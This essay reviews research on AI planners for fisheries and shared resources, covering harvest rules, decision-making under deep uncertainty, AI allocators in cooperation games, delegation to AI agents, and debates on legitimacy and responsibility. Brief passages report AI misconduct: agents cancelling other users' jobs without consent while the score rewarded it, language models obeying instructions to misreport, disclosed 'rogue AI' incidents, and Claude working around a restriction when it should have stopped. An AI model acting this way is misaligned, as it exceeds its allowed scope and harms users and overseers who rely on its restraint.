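*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test on walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Walleye numbers depend on rare years in which far more young fish than usual survive. The simulated managers saw only imperfect surveys, and the team scored each harvest rule over 500 simulations of 1,000 years. The three goals were the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch in which only large "trophy" fish count. Scores are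 comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Best constant fraction | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule with computer-tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned rule using stock weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned rule using stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

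For total catch, the learned rules beat Canada's default by about 9%, but so did a version of the default whose three settings had been tuned by computer. These differences are all small compared with the variation between simulations. The difference was larger for trophy fishing, where the best learned rule scored 32% more than any standard one. It delayed fishing until a large generation had grown up, caught most of it in a short burst and then stopped fishing for a while. It was also the only rule that used the average weight of the fish, and the network without that information did slightly worse than a rule of catching a constant fraction of the fish. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from learning and how much from the extra measurement, although learning did spare the researchers from inventing a formula to use that measurement.

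Neither study shows how a learned rule performs when the fish model is wrong. In the three-species work, the team randomly altered the model's parameters, 100 times at each of several strengths, and the network still outperformed constant escapement. But they retrained it on every altered model. A real manager can't retrain it on the true model of the ecosystem, because nobody knows that model. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest training one network on a range of models.

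### When the better forecast gives the worse quota

When managers are uncertain about a model, choosing the one that forecasts best can lead to poor decisions, even if its forecasts are excellent. Suppose a fish stock grows by 80 tonnes a year when 200 tonnes remain in the water, and by 125 tonnes, its maximum growth, when 500 remain. One model correctly predicts growth of 80 tonnes at a stock of 200 but wrongly puts the peak there. A manager who trusts it leaves 200 tonnes, catches 80 a year and finds the forecast confirmed every time. Another model correctly puts the peak at a stock of 500 tonnes but predicts growth of 250 there, twice the real figure. Its forecasts are wrong every year, but a manager who uses it leaves 500 tonnes and catches 125 a year.

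Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, found this pattern in simulated fisheries. In one, a manager had to balance catches of herring and striped bass against protecting cormorants. Using the more accurate model achieved only 38% of the benefit possible with perfect knowledge, while using a clearly less accurate one achieved nearly 100%. These are constructed cases, and Boettiger says they cannot show how common the trap is in real fisheries. They do show that better prediction does not guarantee a better decision, which matters because prediction is what machine learning most readily improves.

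### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model of the system, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. This matters, for example, when setting a fishing quota. A high quota yields 100 if the stock is healthy and nothing if it is not, while a low quota yields 60 if the stock is healthy and 50 if it is not.

| | Healthy stock | Unhealthy stock | Largest regret |
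|---|---|---|---|
| High quota | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Low quota | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If p is the chance that the stock is healthy, the high quota yields 100p on average and the low quota yields 60p + 50(1 − p), which equals 50 + 10p. The high quota is better on average when p exceeds 5/9, about 0.56. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same conditions. The largest possible regret is 50 for the high quota and 40 for the low quota, so a manager who wants to minimise the largest regret chooses the low quota, whatever p is.

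If biologists estimate p at 0.7, the two rules disagree, and no further fact about the fish can settle which to follow. A company with a hundred fisheries can reasonably go by the average, because good and bad results will roughly cancel out. A village with one fishery may care more about avoiding a year with nothing. Minimising regret can also favour the riskier choice. If the low quota yielded 45 in either case, its largest regret would be 55, compared with 45 for the high quota, so the rule would select the high quota. An AI system can apply any of these rules instantly, but choosing among them is a value judgement.

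Robust decision-making is a method for situations in which nobody can defend a figure for p. It looks for a plan that works acceptably in many futures, not the best plan for the likeliest one. Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, applied it to North Sea cod:

1. *List the options.* The team considered fixed yearly catches and fixed shares of the stock.
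2. *Build a model.* Theirs tracked cod of each age and the profits of the fishery.
3. *List what nobody knows.* This included how many young a given stock produces, how much warmer water reduces that number, and how far the sea will warm.
4. *Set the tests.* A plan had to keep the breeding stock above an official threshold and fishing pressure below an official limit. The team also compared profits with the average for 2000 to 2018.
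5. *Run the options through many futures.* They ran 40,000 combinations up to the year 2100.
6. *Find out where the options fail, and why.* Planners can then revise the options and run them again.

No plan met the conservation tests in every future. Even a catch of 0.02% of the stock met them in only 70% of futures, although the simulations started with a stock that had already recovered from its present depletion. Uncertainty about cod reproduction affected the results about as much as the level of fishing did.

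The analysis could still rule some plans out. Raising the harvest from about 20% of the stock to 25% increased the risk of failing the conservation tests from a half to nearly 100%, and did little or nothing to improve the chance of a normal profit. Below about 18%, more fishing made a normal profit more likely but passing the conservation tests less likely, so somebody has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. The probabilities also depend on a judgement about which futures to simulate, because each one counts equally and a different range of assumptions about cod reproduction would have changed the results.

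### Learning while managing

Adaptive management treats each decision as a chance to learn. A manager starts with several models of the stock, weights each by how believable it seems, and sets a quota. Each model predicts next year's stock. When the survey results arrive, the manager gives more weight to the models that came closest, sets a new quota and repeats the process.

Fishery managers have good reason to keep revising their plans. *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment* finds that the productivity of fish stocks around the world shifts over time. Allowing for these shifts, it forecasts that only one in five depleted stocks will recover within a decade, even if fishing is kept slightly below the rate meant to give the largest sustainable catch. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) reports that, for three stocks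 with changing productivity, adaptive harvest rules can better protect the fish in poor periods and raise catches in good ones.

Even when a manager can learn from early results, there is more reason to start cautiously if mistakes are permanent. Suppose the quota decision covers two years, and the first year's fishing reveals whether the stock is healthy. Starting low earns 160 in total from a healthy stock (60, then 100) and 100 from an unhealthy one. Starting high earns 200 from a healthy stock. If an unhealthy stock survives the first year, the manager can switch to the low quota and earn 50, so starting high is better on average when p, the probability that the stock is healthy, exceeds 5/9. If an unhealthy stock instead collapses for good, the manager earns nothing from it, and the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.65, starting high is therefore better if an unhealthy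 stock would survive the first year, and starting low is better if it would collapse.

Some ecosystems can recover, but recovery takes much more effort than preventing the damage would have. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, simulated an ecosystem under growing environmental stress. The stress begins at 0.19, and the ecosystem collapses at about 0.215. Lowering the stress to 0.21 does not restore it, because recovery begins only when the stress falls to 0.165.

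One manager in the simulation exactly offset each year's worsening. This kept the ecosystem so near the threshold that random shocks eventually pushed it over in most runs. A learned rule spent more at the start to move the ecosystem further from the threshold, and abandoned only 3 of 100 runs as too costly to rescue. The rule had the advantage of training in a simulation, where it could cross the threshold any number of times. On a real lake, managers might have to cross the threshold to find out exactly where it is.

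Updating can also lead managers into the forecast trap. Boettiger simulated an adaptive manager who began with 99% of the weight on the model that gave good quotas. The manager shifted weight towards another model because it forecast better, and both catches and fish numbers ended up lower than if the manager had learned nothing. Learning still did harm when the manager could consider 42 models.

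### People predict badly too

People working without AI may do no better. *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) reviews years of experiments in which volunteers managed simulated worlds with complicated hidden dynamics. Most had some early successes, but about 90% ended in collapse or lasting failure. These volunteers settled on an explanation too soon, defended it against the evidence and blamed outside causes for their failures. The successful 10% tolerated ambiguity better, looked for causes and kept questioning their own views. People can easily pick out the better habits from a list, but Grisogono expects most to abandon them once in charge.

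Real fisheries have suffered from similar mistakes. Argentine hake declined sharply between 1986 and 2014 while catches fell only slowly, and *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* attributes the severe overfishing to harvest rules that treated population surveys as exact. The rule that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained on a simple fishery would have set lower catches in every year and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered, but human managers did so poorly that their results would be easy to improve on.

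Grisogono gives three reasons to keep people involved. People need to work with AI systems for a time before they can trust them, and experienced officials know things that no database contains. A long enough partnership could remove both of these reasons by building that trust and giving the systems that knowledge. The third reason is that people may not want to be excluded from running their own societies, however well the AI performs.

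The limits on knowledge also differ in how long they will last, and limited search is the easiest to remove. The three-species network took at most an hour to train on two commercial graphics processors, and current AI systems could try far more rules on far more models than any committee could. This wider search would help with interacting species and stress-testing, and perhaps with the forecast trap, since Boettiger recommends considering a broader set of models.

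Machine-learning models should also get better at generalising. Han, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *A synergistic future for AI and ecology*, explain that these models often handle unexpected disturbances badly because they learn from data about one system. Building known science into a model, such as the rule that water cannot appear from nowhere, can keep its predictions realistic where data are scarce. More capable AI might also discover how cod reproduction responds to heat, which would turn some deep uncertainty into ordinary uncertainty.

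Even a very capable planner would face other limits. It would have no records of a climate that has not yet occurred, and the warming of the North Sea depends partly on political choices that people have not yet made. A better planner could be more careful about irreversible steps than people have been, and could show them exactly what they would give up by being cautious. But it could not learn from studying the fish how much certain income a village should give up to avoid a small chance of losing its fishery.

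## What happened when AI was given decisions about shared resources

A fishery manager has to predict how people will respond to a quota as well as how the fish population will change. The strongest evidence for delegating such decisions comes from experiments in which an AI system managed a shared resource for real people playing for money. The AI often did much better than the rules researchers compared it with.

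### Four players and a field of flowers

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had groups of four strangers share a pool of 200 units, presented as flowers in a field. In each round, a planner offered each player part of the pool, and the players decided how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40% and went back into the pool, which could not hold more than 200 units or recover from zero. The game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know that.

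The pool stays full indefinitely if every player keeps about 29% of each offer. When the pool is full at 200 units, the players together keep 57 and return 143, which grow back to 200. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks by 30% each round. Each player is tempted to keep more than 29% and let the others refill the pool.

The team first tested simple rules for dividing the pool. The equal rule offers each player a quarter of it, the proportional rule divides it according to what each player returned in the previous round, and a third rule averages the two. If all four players receive 50 units, three return 36 each and the fourth returns nothing, the pool then holds 108 × 1.4, or about 151 units. Under the equal rule, everyone's next offer falls to 38, including the free rider's. Under the proportional rule, the three contributors' offers stay at 50 each and the free rider's falls to zero.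 A player with no offer has nothing to return, so the free rider is permanently excluded.

To build the AI planner, the researchers recorded 537 games played by other people. They trained neural networks to imitate those players, then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on the imitations. Its reward was the total amount the four players kept over 40 rounds. Finally, they tested the planner on new people.

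The first experiment involved 640 people in 160 groups, 40 for each way of dividing the pool. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality in the players' total earnings, and 0 means everyone earned the same.

| Planner | Games in which the pool lasted | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Average of the two rules | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
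| Proportional rule | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | at least a third | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the AI planner earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the highest-earning of the three simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal. Earnings were even more equal under the equal rule, but only because the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little.

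### What the planner had learned

The AI planner shared the pool differently depending on how much was in it. When the pool was low, it favoured the players who gave back the most and cut off free riders, typically for one to five rounds. It then made the free riders a generous offer, which tended to bring them back into the game. When the pool was nearly full, it shared more equally. Nobody had trained it to promote equality, but among the games that lasted, those with higher total earnings also had more equal earnings.

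Koster and colleagues then wrote a much simpler rule that imitates this behaviour. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, giving the equal rule a weight of

w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the number of units in the pool. The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives about 4 units when the pool holds 180, about 15 when it holds 190, and 50 when it is full. In simulations, rules that readmitted free riders sooner did worse, because the offers were too small for those players to take a real part in the game.

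In the second experiment, with 40 new groups for each planner, the AI and the simple rule both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule. Earnings under the AI and the simple rule did not differ reliably, but the simple rule produced less inequality. For the third experiment, the team retrained the AI on data from 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The retrained AI produced higher earnings, but again with more inequality.

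Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, because the researchers explained to one set of players how the simple rule worked but told the others only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, a rule that people can understand has an advantage over a neural network whose policy even its designers found hard to explain. The ratings also suggest that players cared about more than total earnings, the only goal the researchers had given the AI.

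A final experiment tested whether the AI's advantage would fade once people got used to the AI. Groups played three games in a row, and the researchers told groups under the proportional rule about the 29% figure. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule.

None of these experiments compared the AI with a human planner. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier one that did. Players started each round with different amounts of money, chose how much to put into a common fund, and later voted on how to share it out. Researchers trained a network to win those votes. It rewarded people for the fraction of their money they gave, so giving 2 coins out of 4 earned as much credit as giving 5 out of 10. Players who contributed a small fraction got little back. The network won more votes than the researchers'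 own rules and more than other participants who took the planner's role.

That is direct evidence that a machine can outperform people at dividing a common fund, although those people were volunteers, not experienced officials. A community that governs itself would be a harder comparison. Koster and colleagues note that people cooperate more when they can talk, vote to exclude free riders, punish them or agree on binding contracts, none of which their players could do. An irrigation association usually has several of these tools already, and the experiments do not show how much an AI planner would add.

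### An adviser that players could ignore

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) gave its AI planner less power. Sixteen players were linked in a network, and in each round every player chose whether to cooperate with all of their neighbours. Cooperating cost 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A player with four neighbours therefore paid 0.20 to give them 0.40 in total, and received anything back only if neighbours cooperated too. After each round, the planner recommended links to make or break, and players could refuse.

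Across all groups, about 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. The table gives the rates after 15 rounds.

| Planner | Final cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates cooperators from free riders | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 77.7% |

The AI planner recommended links that put free riders in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them, and many began to cooperate. Its recommendations were conciliatory early in the game and more protective of cooperators later. Free riders never earned less on average than cooperators, so the planner cannot have succeeded by making free riding unprofitable.

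McKee and colleagues also turned this strategy into a simple rule. When only one player in a linked pair has cooperated, the rule recommends breaking the link with a probability of 4.8% in the first round, rising to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the AI had. Cooperation fell sharply under a planner that simply created as many links as possible.

In both projects, the AI found a strategy the researchers had not thought of, and people could then use a simplified version without the AI. Delegating the search for a strategy to the AI brought most of the benefit, and the group did not need to leave a neural network in charge. This may not hold for harder problems, where the best strategy may be too complex to state as a short rule. Even in the flower game, the retrained AI earned more than its simple imitation.

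Writing the strategy down also lets people object to it. The river valley's farmers might reject a policy that saves more water if it leaves those who take too much at least as well off as everyone else.

### Agents that play on someone's behalf

People can also delegate individually, each sending an AI agent to act for them. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game that represents problems such as climate action. In their version of the game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20, whereas if nobody pays,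 each can expect to keep only 4 on average.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when people set up their own agents, 7 of 8 did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment because its owner can't react in anger when someone else pays too little, or give in to the temptation to stop paying.

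These samples are small. If choosing an agent made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would appear by chance about one time in five. Groups of three people and three agents did about as well as groups of people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

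A larger follow-up found almost the opposite result. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 115 groups of four, each with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss if they missed it. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the groups that used agents. When the choices were 0, 2 and 4, success rates did not reliably differ.

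People who delegated paid into the account more often, and when there were three choices their groups also paid more in total, so selfishness does not explain the agents' failures. However, some groups paid far too much and others fell just short, because nobody could adjust an agent during the game. People who played for themselves could watch the total and change what they paid, but failure seemed to discourage them more. When the researchers unexpectedly offered a second game, groups that had failed without agents tended to pay less than groups that had succeeded, while people whose agents had failed raised their contributions. Only seven groups playing for themselves had failed, so the evidence for their discouragement is thin.

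More capable agents could correct their payments as the game went on, so this lack of precision should disappear. But an agent that can change course at any time may lose some of the commitment that made delegation useful. For a river, a sensible compromise might be an agent that can raise its owner's contribution in a dry month but cannot withdraw from the agreement.

### Setting a goal and not asking how

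An agent can also make it easier for its owner to behave badly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to tell a machine how to report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave the instruction:

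| How people instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Choosing a set of examples to train it | about 50% |
| Turning a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

With explicit rules, a person who wanted to cheat had to write down that a 2 should become a 6. With the dial, they could ask for profit without specifying how the machine should get it. The results were similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

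Fishing companies face a similar temptation when they report their catches. An owner who would not write a false number might still tell an agent to get the most out of the season. Setting an objective function also lets the owner avoid asking for a false number outright. In the die experiment, the machine behind the dial was a very simple program, so the effect came from the people using it and would not disappear just because the machines became more capable.

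In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human assistants or language models. When told to cheat fully, the human assistants complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse. The most effective safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's own instruction. General reminders about honesty worked less well, so a fisheries agency would probably need to spell out which kinds of false report it forbids.

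### One agent for everyone, or one each

Even when each user has a capable AI agent, the agents still have to share limited resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested five recent models in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. There was never enough for everyone to get all they wanted, but useful compromises were possible.

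The teams did worse in every setting, even when their agents could message each other. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, one agent often completed the order before reading the message containing the request.

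With the computing budget, larger teams had more trouble getting started. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score counted the value of finished work and not whether anyone had agreed to give up their share. Similarly, an agent could raise the valley's total harvest by taking water from one farm without asking.

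Agents can also be too cautious with a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that left some of a resource idle after seeing that it could support more use. In one test, each group of nine agents could complete all its jobs only if at least six used one resource and at least two used another. Showing each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed the overall split between the resources, but it made the choices within groups more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups then completed every job.

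These results seem to favour a single AI system for the whole valley, but Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the teams' results. In the software queue, teams that knew the release manager's order of priority and which change to drop reached 97% of the best outcome, more than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent to rank jobs by value helped Claude teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not teams of sixteen.

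Many of these fixes gave the agents a shared set of priorities that the researchers or a manager had already chosen. People in the valley disagree about the priorities themselves, and a single agent would need a set of priorities too.

Agents outside the laboratory can also go wrong in more ways than a planner that can only divide a pool. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI called two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

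### How a fishery differs from the games

All of these games involve real conflicts of interest, which makes them better evidence than a chess match. They are still much tamer problems than managing a fishery, because people set the goal, the rules and the scoring before the AI began.

| | In the flower game | In a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The most total earnings for four players | Catches, jobs, wildlife and local traditions, in disputed proportions |
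| Growth of the resource | Exactly 40% of what players return | Uncertain, and changing as the sea warms |
| State of the resource | The planner sees the exact number | Surveys give rough estimates |
| Who counts | Four players | Crews, buyers, other countries, future generations |
| Enforcement | Nobody can take more than the offer | Boats can exceed quotas or misreport catches |
| Failure | The players start a new game | The stock may never recover |

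Better sensors and models would improve knowledge of the fish, but predicting how people behave could be harder. In the flower game, the imitation players behaved almost exactly like real ones, but the researchers could record hundreds of complete games before training the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a planner needs a good model of how people respond to its policy, but people can respond only once the policy exists. Repeated testing and retraining solves this in a short game, but each cycle in a fishery could take years.

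An AI planner trained on simulated people can also choose policies that real people would reject. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss an AI system that set taxes in a simulated economy to balance productivity and equality. It chose rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few voters would accept. Real people might also learn to manipulate the planner. If fishing crews knew that their behaviour this year would train next year's quota system, they could fish differently to influence it.

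Even if all this went well, people would still have to choose the goal. In the third flower experiment, that meant choosing between the retrained AI's higher total earnings and the simple rule's more equal ones. Players rated the simple rule more highly, but their approval does not give it the authority to set a quota.

Tacchetti and colleagues call most of this research proof of concept and say that practitioners do not consider such systems ready for real policy. Koster and colleagues hope that machine learning will help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers". They suggest running real-world trials in settings where experiments are safe, such as auctions, online communities and amusement park queues.

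## Whether a machine may decide: legitimacy, responsibility and practical wisdom

Suppose an AI planner managed the river valley's water for twenty years and did it as well as the best planner managed the flowers. Some people would still object to giving it the whole decision. They might say that the people bound by a decision should have a say in it, that somebody must answer for it, that it takes a kind of wisdom machines lack, or that deciding is valuable in itself. Because the example assumes the AI decides well, these objections can't rely on it deciding badly, and the one about wisdom has trouble avoiding that.

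### A say in the decision, and reasons for it

A water plan is coercive because a farmer who pumps more than it allows pays a fine, whether or not the farmer agreed to it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher calls a public decision process legitimate if it has the property that gives it the right to exercise this sort of authority. Some philosophers think only good results confer legitimacy, and others think only a good procedure does. Danaher thinks both count. If only results mattered, an inquiry could mistreat its witnesses whenever that made the verdict more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, nobody could fault a respectful process that clearly led to disaster.

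Algocracy is rule by algorithm. Danaher uses the word for any system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within it. No machine has to seize power, and people may still supervise. The argument against it is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
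3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar items together, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm puts each item wherever there is free space. This saves time and reduces waste, but staff can find nothing unless the software plots their route. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works. Danaher argues that this level of understanding is not enough when a government is using its power over someone. A taxpayer who learns only that the software picks out likely evaders cannot challenge the factors it used. Danaher thinks that respect for citizens as equals requires giving them that chance, though they need not understand every line of code.

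Danaher gives three reasons why such openness is hard to achieve. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine-learning systems form rules that even their programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm sits on top of many older ones. A parliament could change the secrecy laws. The other two obstacles may shrink as AI improves. Researchers reduced much of the flower-game planner's behaviour to a one-line formula, and more capable systems may be able to explain other systems.

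Better technology could one day meet the demand for understanding but not the demand for participation, because under full outsourcing nobody has to agree to the plan. A farmer might get a clear explanation of why the orchard will receive no water this summer and still have had no part in the decision.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the emphasis on opacity. Volkov argues that an opaque government loses legitimacy because opacity leads it to breach its duties to the public and violate the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need a different foundation for their view. This is a fair point about the machine, but the water authority owed the farmers reasons before it bought any software,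 and it still does. The farmers can hold whoever installed the system to Timcke's (2025) three conditions for the legitimate use of power: equality before the law, the consent of the governed and sufficient justification.

Algorithms may also make a procedure fairer. Danaher discusses Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because designers can build their own biases into a system, but it is a useful warning that some people, such as a landowner who is friends with the water commissioner, may prefer human officials because they expect favourable treatment.

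### The central bank reply

Democracies already delegate many decisions. A central bank can change interest rates without a vote in parliament, and few of the people whose mortgage payments rise could follow its economic models. Expert agencies decide which medicines a pharmacy may sell. Most people accept these arrangements because an elected legislature created each body, gave it a task and can change its powers or abolish it. A legislature could arguably put an AI system in charge of a river on the same terms, and the farmers would have their say by electing the people who can take that power back.

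Billi and Labraña (2025), in *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?*, unintentionally strengthen this reply. They argue that experts get their authority not only from competence but also from institutions, which confer it through training, certificates and official roles, as with doctors in a hospital. They conclude that AI falls short of human experts in social legitimacy, particularly in decisions about climate and sustainability. But if institutions can confer authority on a person, they could in principle confer it on a machine, so AI may have that legitimacy in twenty years.

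The reply defeats the claim that an AI system may never make a binding public decision, but it falls well short of justifying full outsourcing. This is because a central bank usually works towards a goal set in law, such as stable prices. If the legislature likewise decided how to balance farms, city and wetland and left the AI system to work out the weekly releases, the arrangement would be a partnership.

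A legislature could go further and let the machine set the goals as well, keeping only the power to revoke its mandate. The arrangement would be legitimate only to the extent that legislators could actually use that power. They would need enough information to see when something had gone wrong, and officials who still knew how to run the river. Revoking the mandate would also have to be enough to stop the damage. The power to revoke is most useful when decisions are easy to reverse, and few decisions about wicked problems are. If farmers have spent fifteen years planting orchards under the machine's plan, the legislature can repeal the mandate, but it cannot return water to the wetland without ruining the farmers.

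The reply also assumes that the legislature had the authority to delegate. Suppose an Indigenous people fished the upper river long before the state existed, and a treaty entitles them to decide jointly with the state what happens there. The legislature cannot by itself delegate a power it shares with them. Their claim would hold even if a machine knew as much about the fish as they do, because it concerns who may decide. A planner such as CAPTAIN could protect the fishing grounds with a constraint and still leave the fishers with no authority.

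The fishers need not avoid AI. If their own council chose to delegate its share of the decision and could withdraw it, the central bank reply would work as well for them as for a parliament. Local communities without a treaty have a different claim, based mainly on how heavily the decision affects them. A national legislature can more plausibly decide on their behalf, though a village that stands to lose its only fishery could reasonably ask for more say than its share of the national vote.

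### Who answers when the plan fails

If the planner has "no right to be wrong", as Rittel and Webber put it, and a machine does the planning, it is unclear who has done wrong when the plan fails. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name with roughly this argument:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
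2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. For some of what such machines do, therefore, nobody can fairly hold any person responsible.

An ordinary machine's operating manual describes how it should behave, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that learns from the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. The mistake may not be a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it must face the gap in responsibility they create.

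It is acceptable for a lift to learn this way because most of its errors delay somebody by a few minutes, but an error in the valley could ruin a farm's season.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of several gaps. The examples from the valley are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | In the river valley |
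|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves the blame | The springs dry up, and no programmer, data supplier or official could have foreseen it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The engineer who closed the gates cannot tell a neighbour why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify the decision to a public body | The director refers questions to a contractor, who cites trade secrets |
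| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The software team improves the forecasts and never thinks about the wetland |

Large bureaucracies produced some of these gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have made it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that computers have added to the problem by moving much of the discretion from officials who met citizens in person to the programmers who turn laws into software and the analysts who prepare the data. Many of these programmers and analysts work for private companies. When automated welfare systems in some US states made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not explain them. A contract that required disclosure might help, but a more intelligent system would not solve this by itself.

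A simple reply to these arguments is that the body that deploys the system can answer for it. The water authority chose the machine, knew that it would keep learning and wanted the benefits. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, and the same reasoning applies to an authority that installs a learning system after reading the warning. The law could also require the authority to compensate farmers without proof that an official foresaw the harm.

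Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept learning machines on similar terms, provided that the machines lower the overall risk and keep each person's risk as low as is technically feasible. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that treating AI systems as objects is as appropriate as treating a car that way, and anger doesn't fit a car that breaks down. It concludes that AI systems therefore leave our practice of holding people responsible intact.

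Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume a standard of reasonable care when lawyers are still arguing about what reasonable care with AI would be. For the sluice gates, that standard may become settled over time. The authority could promise that the gates will deliver the agreed flow on 99 days out of 100, and pay for the days when they don't.

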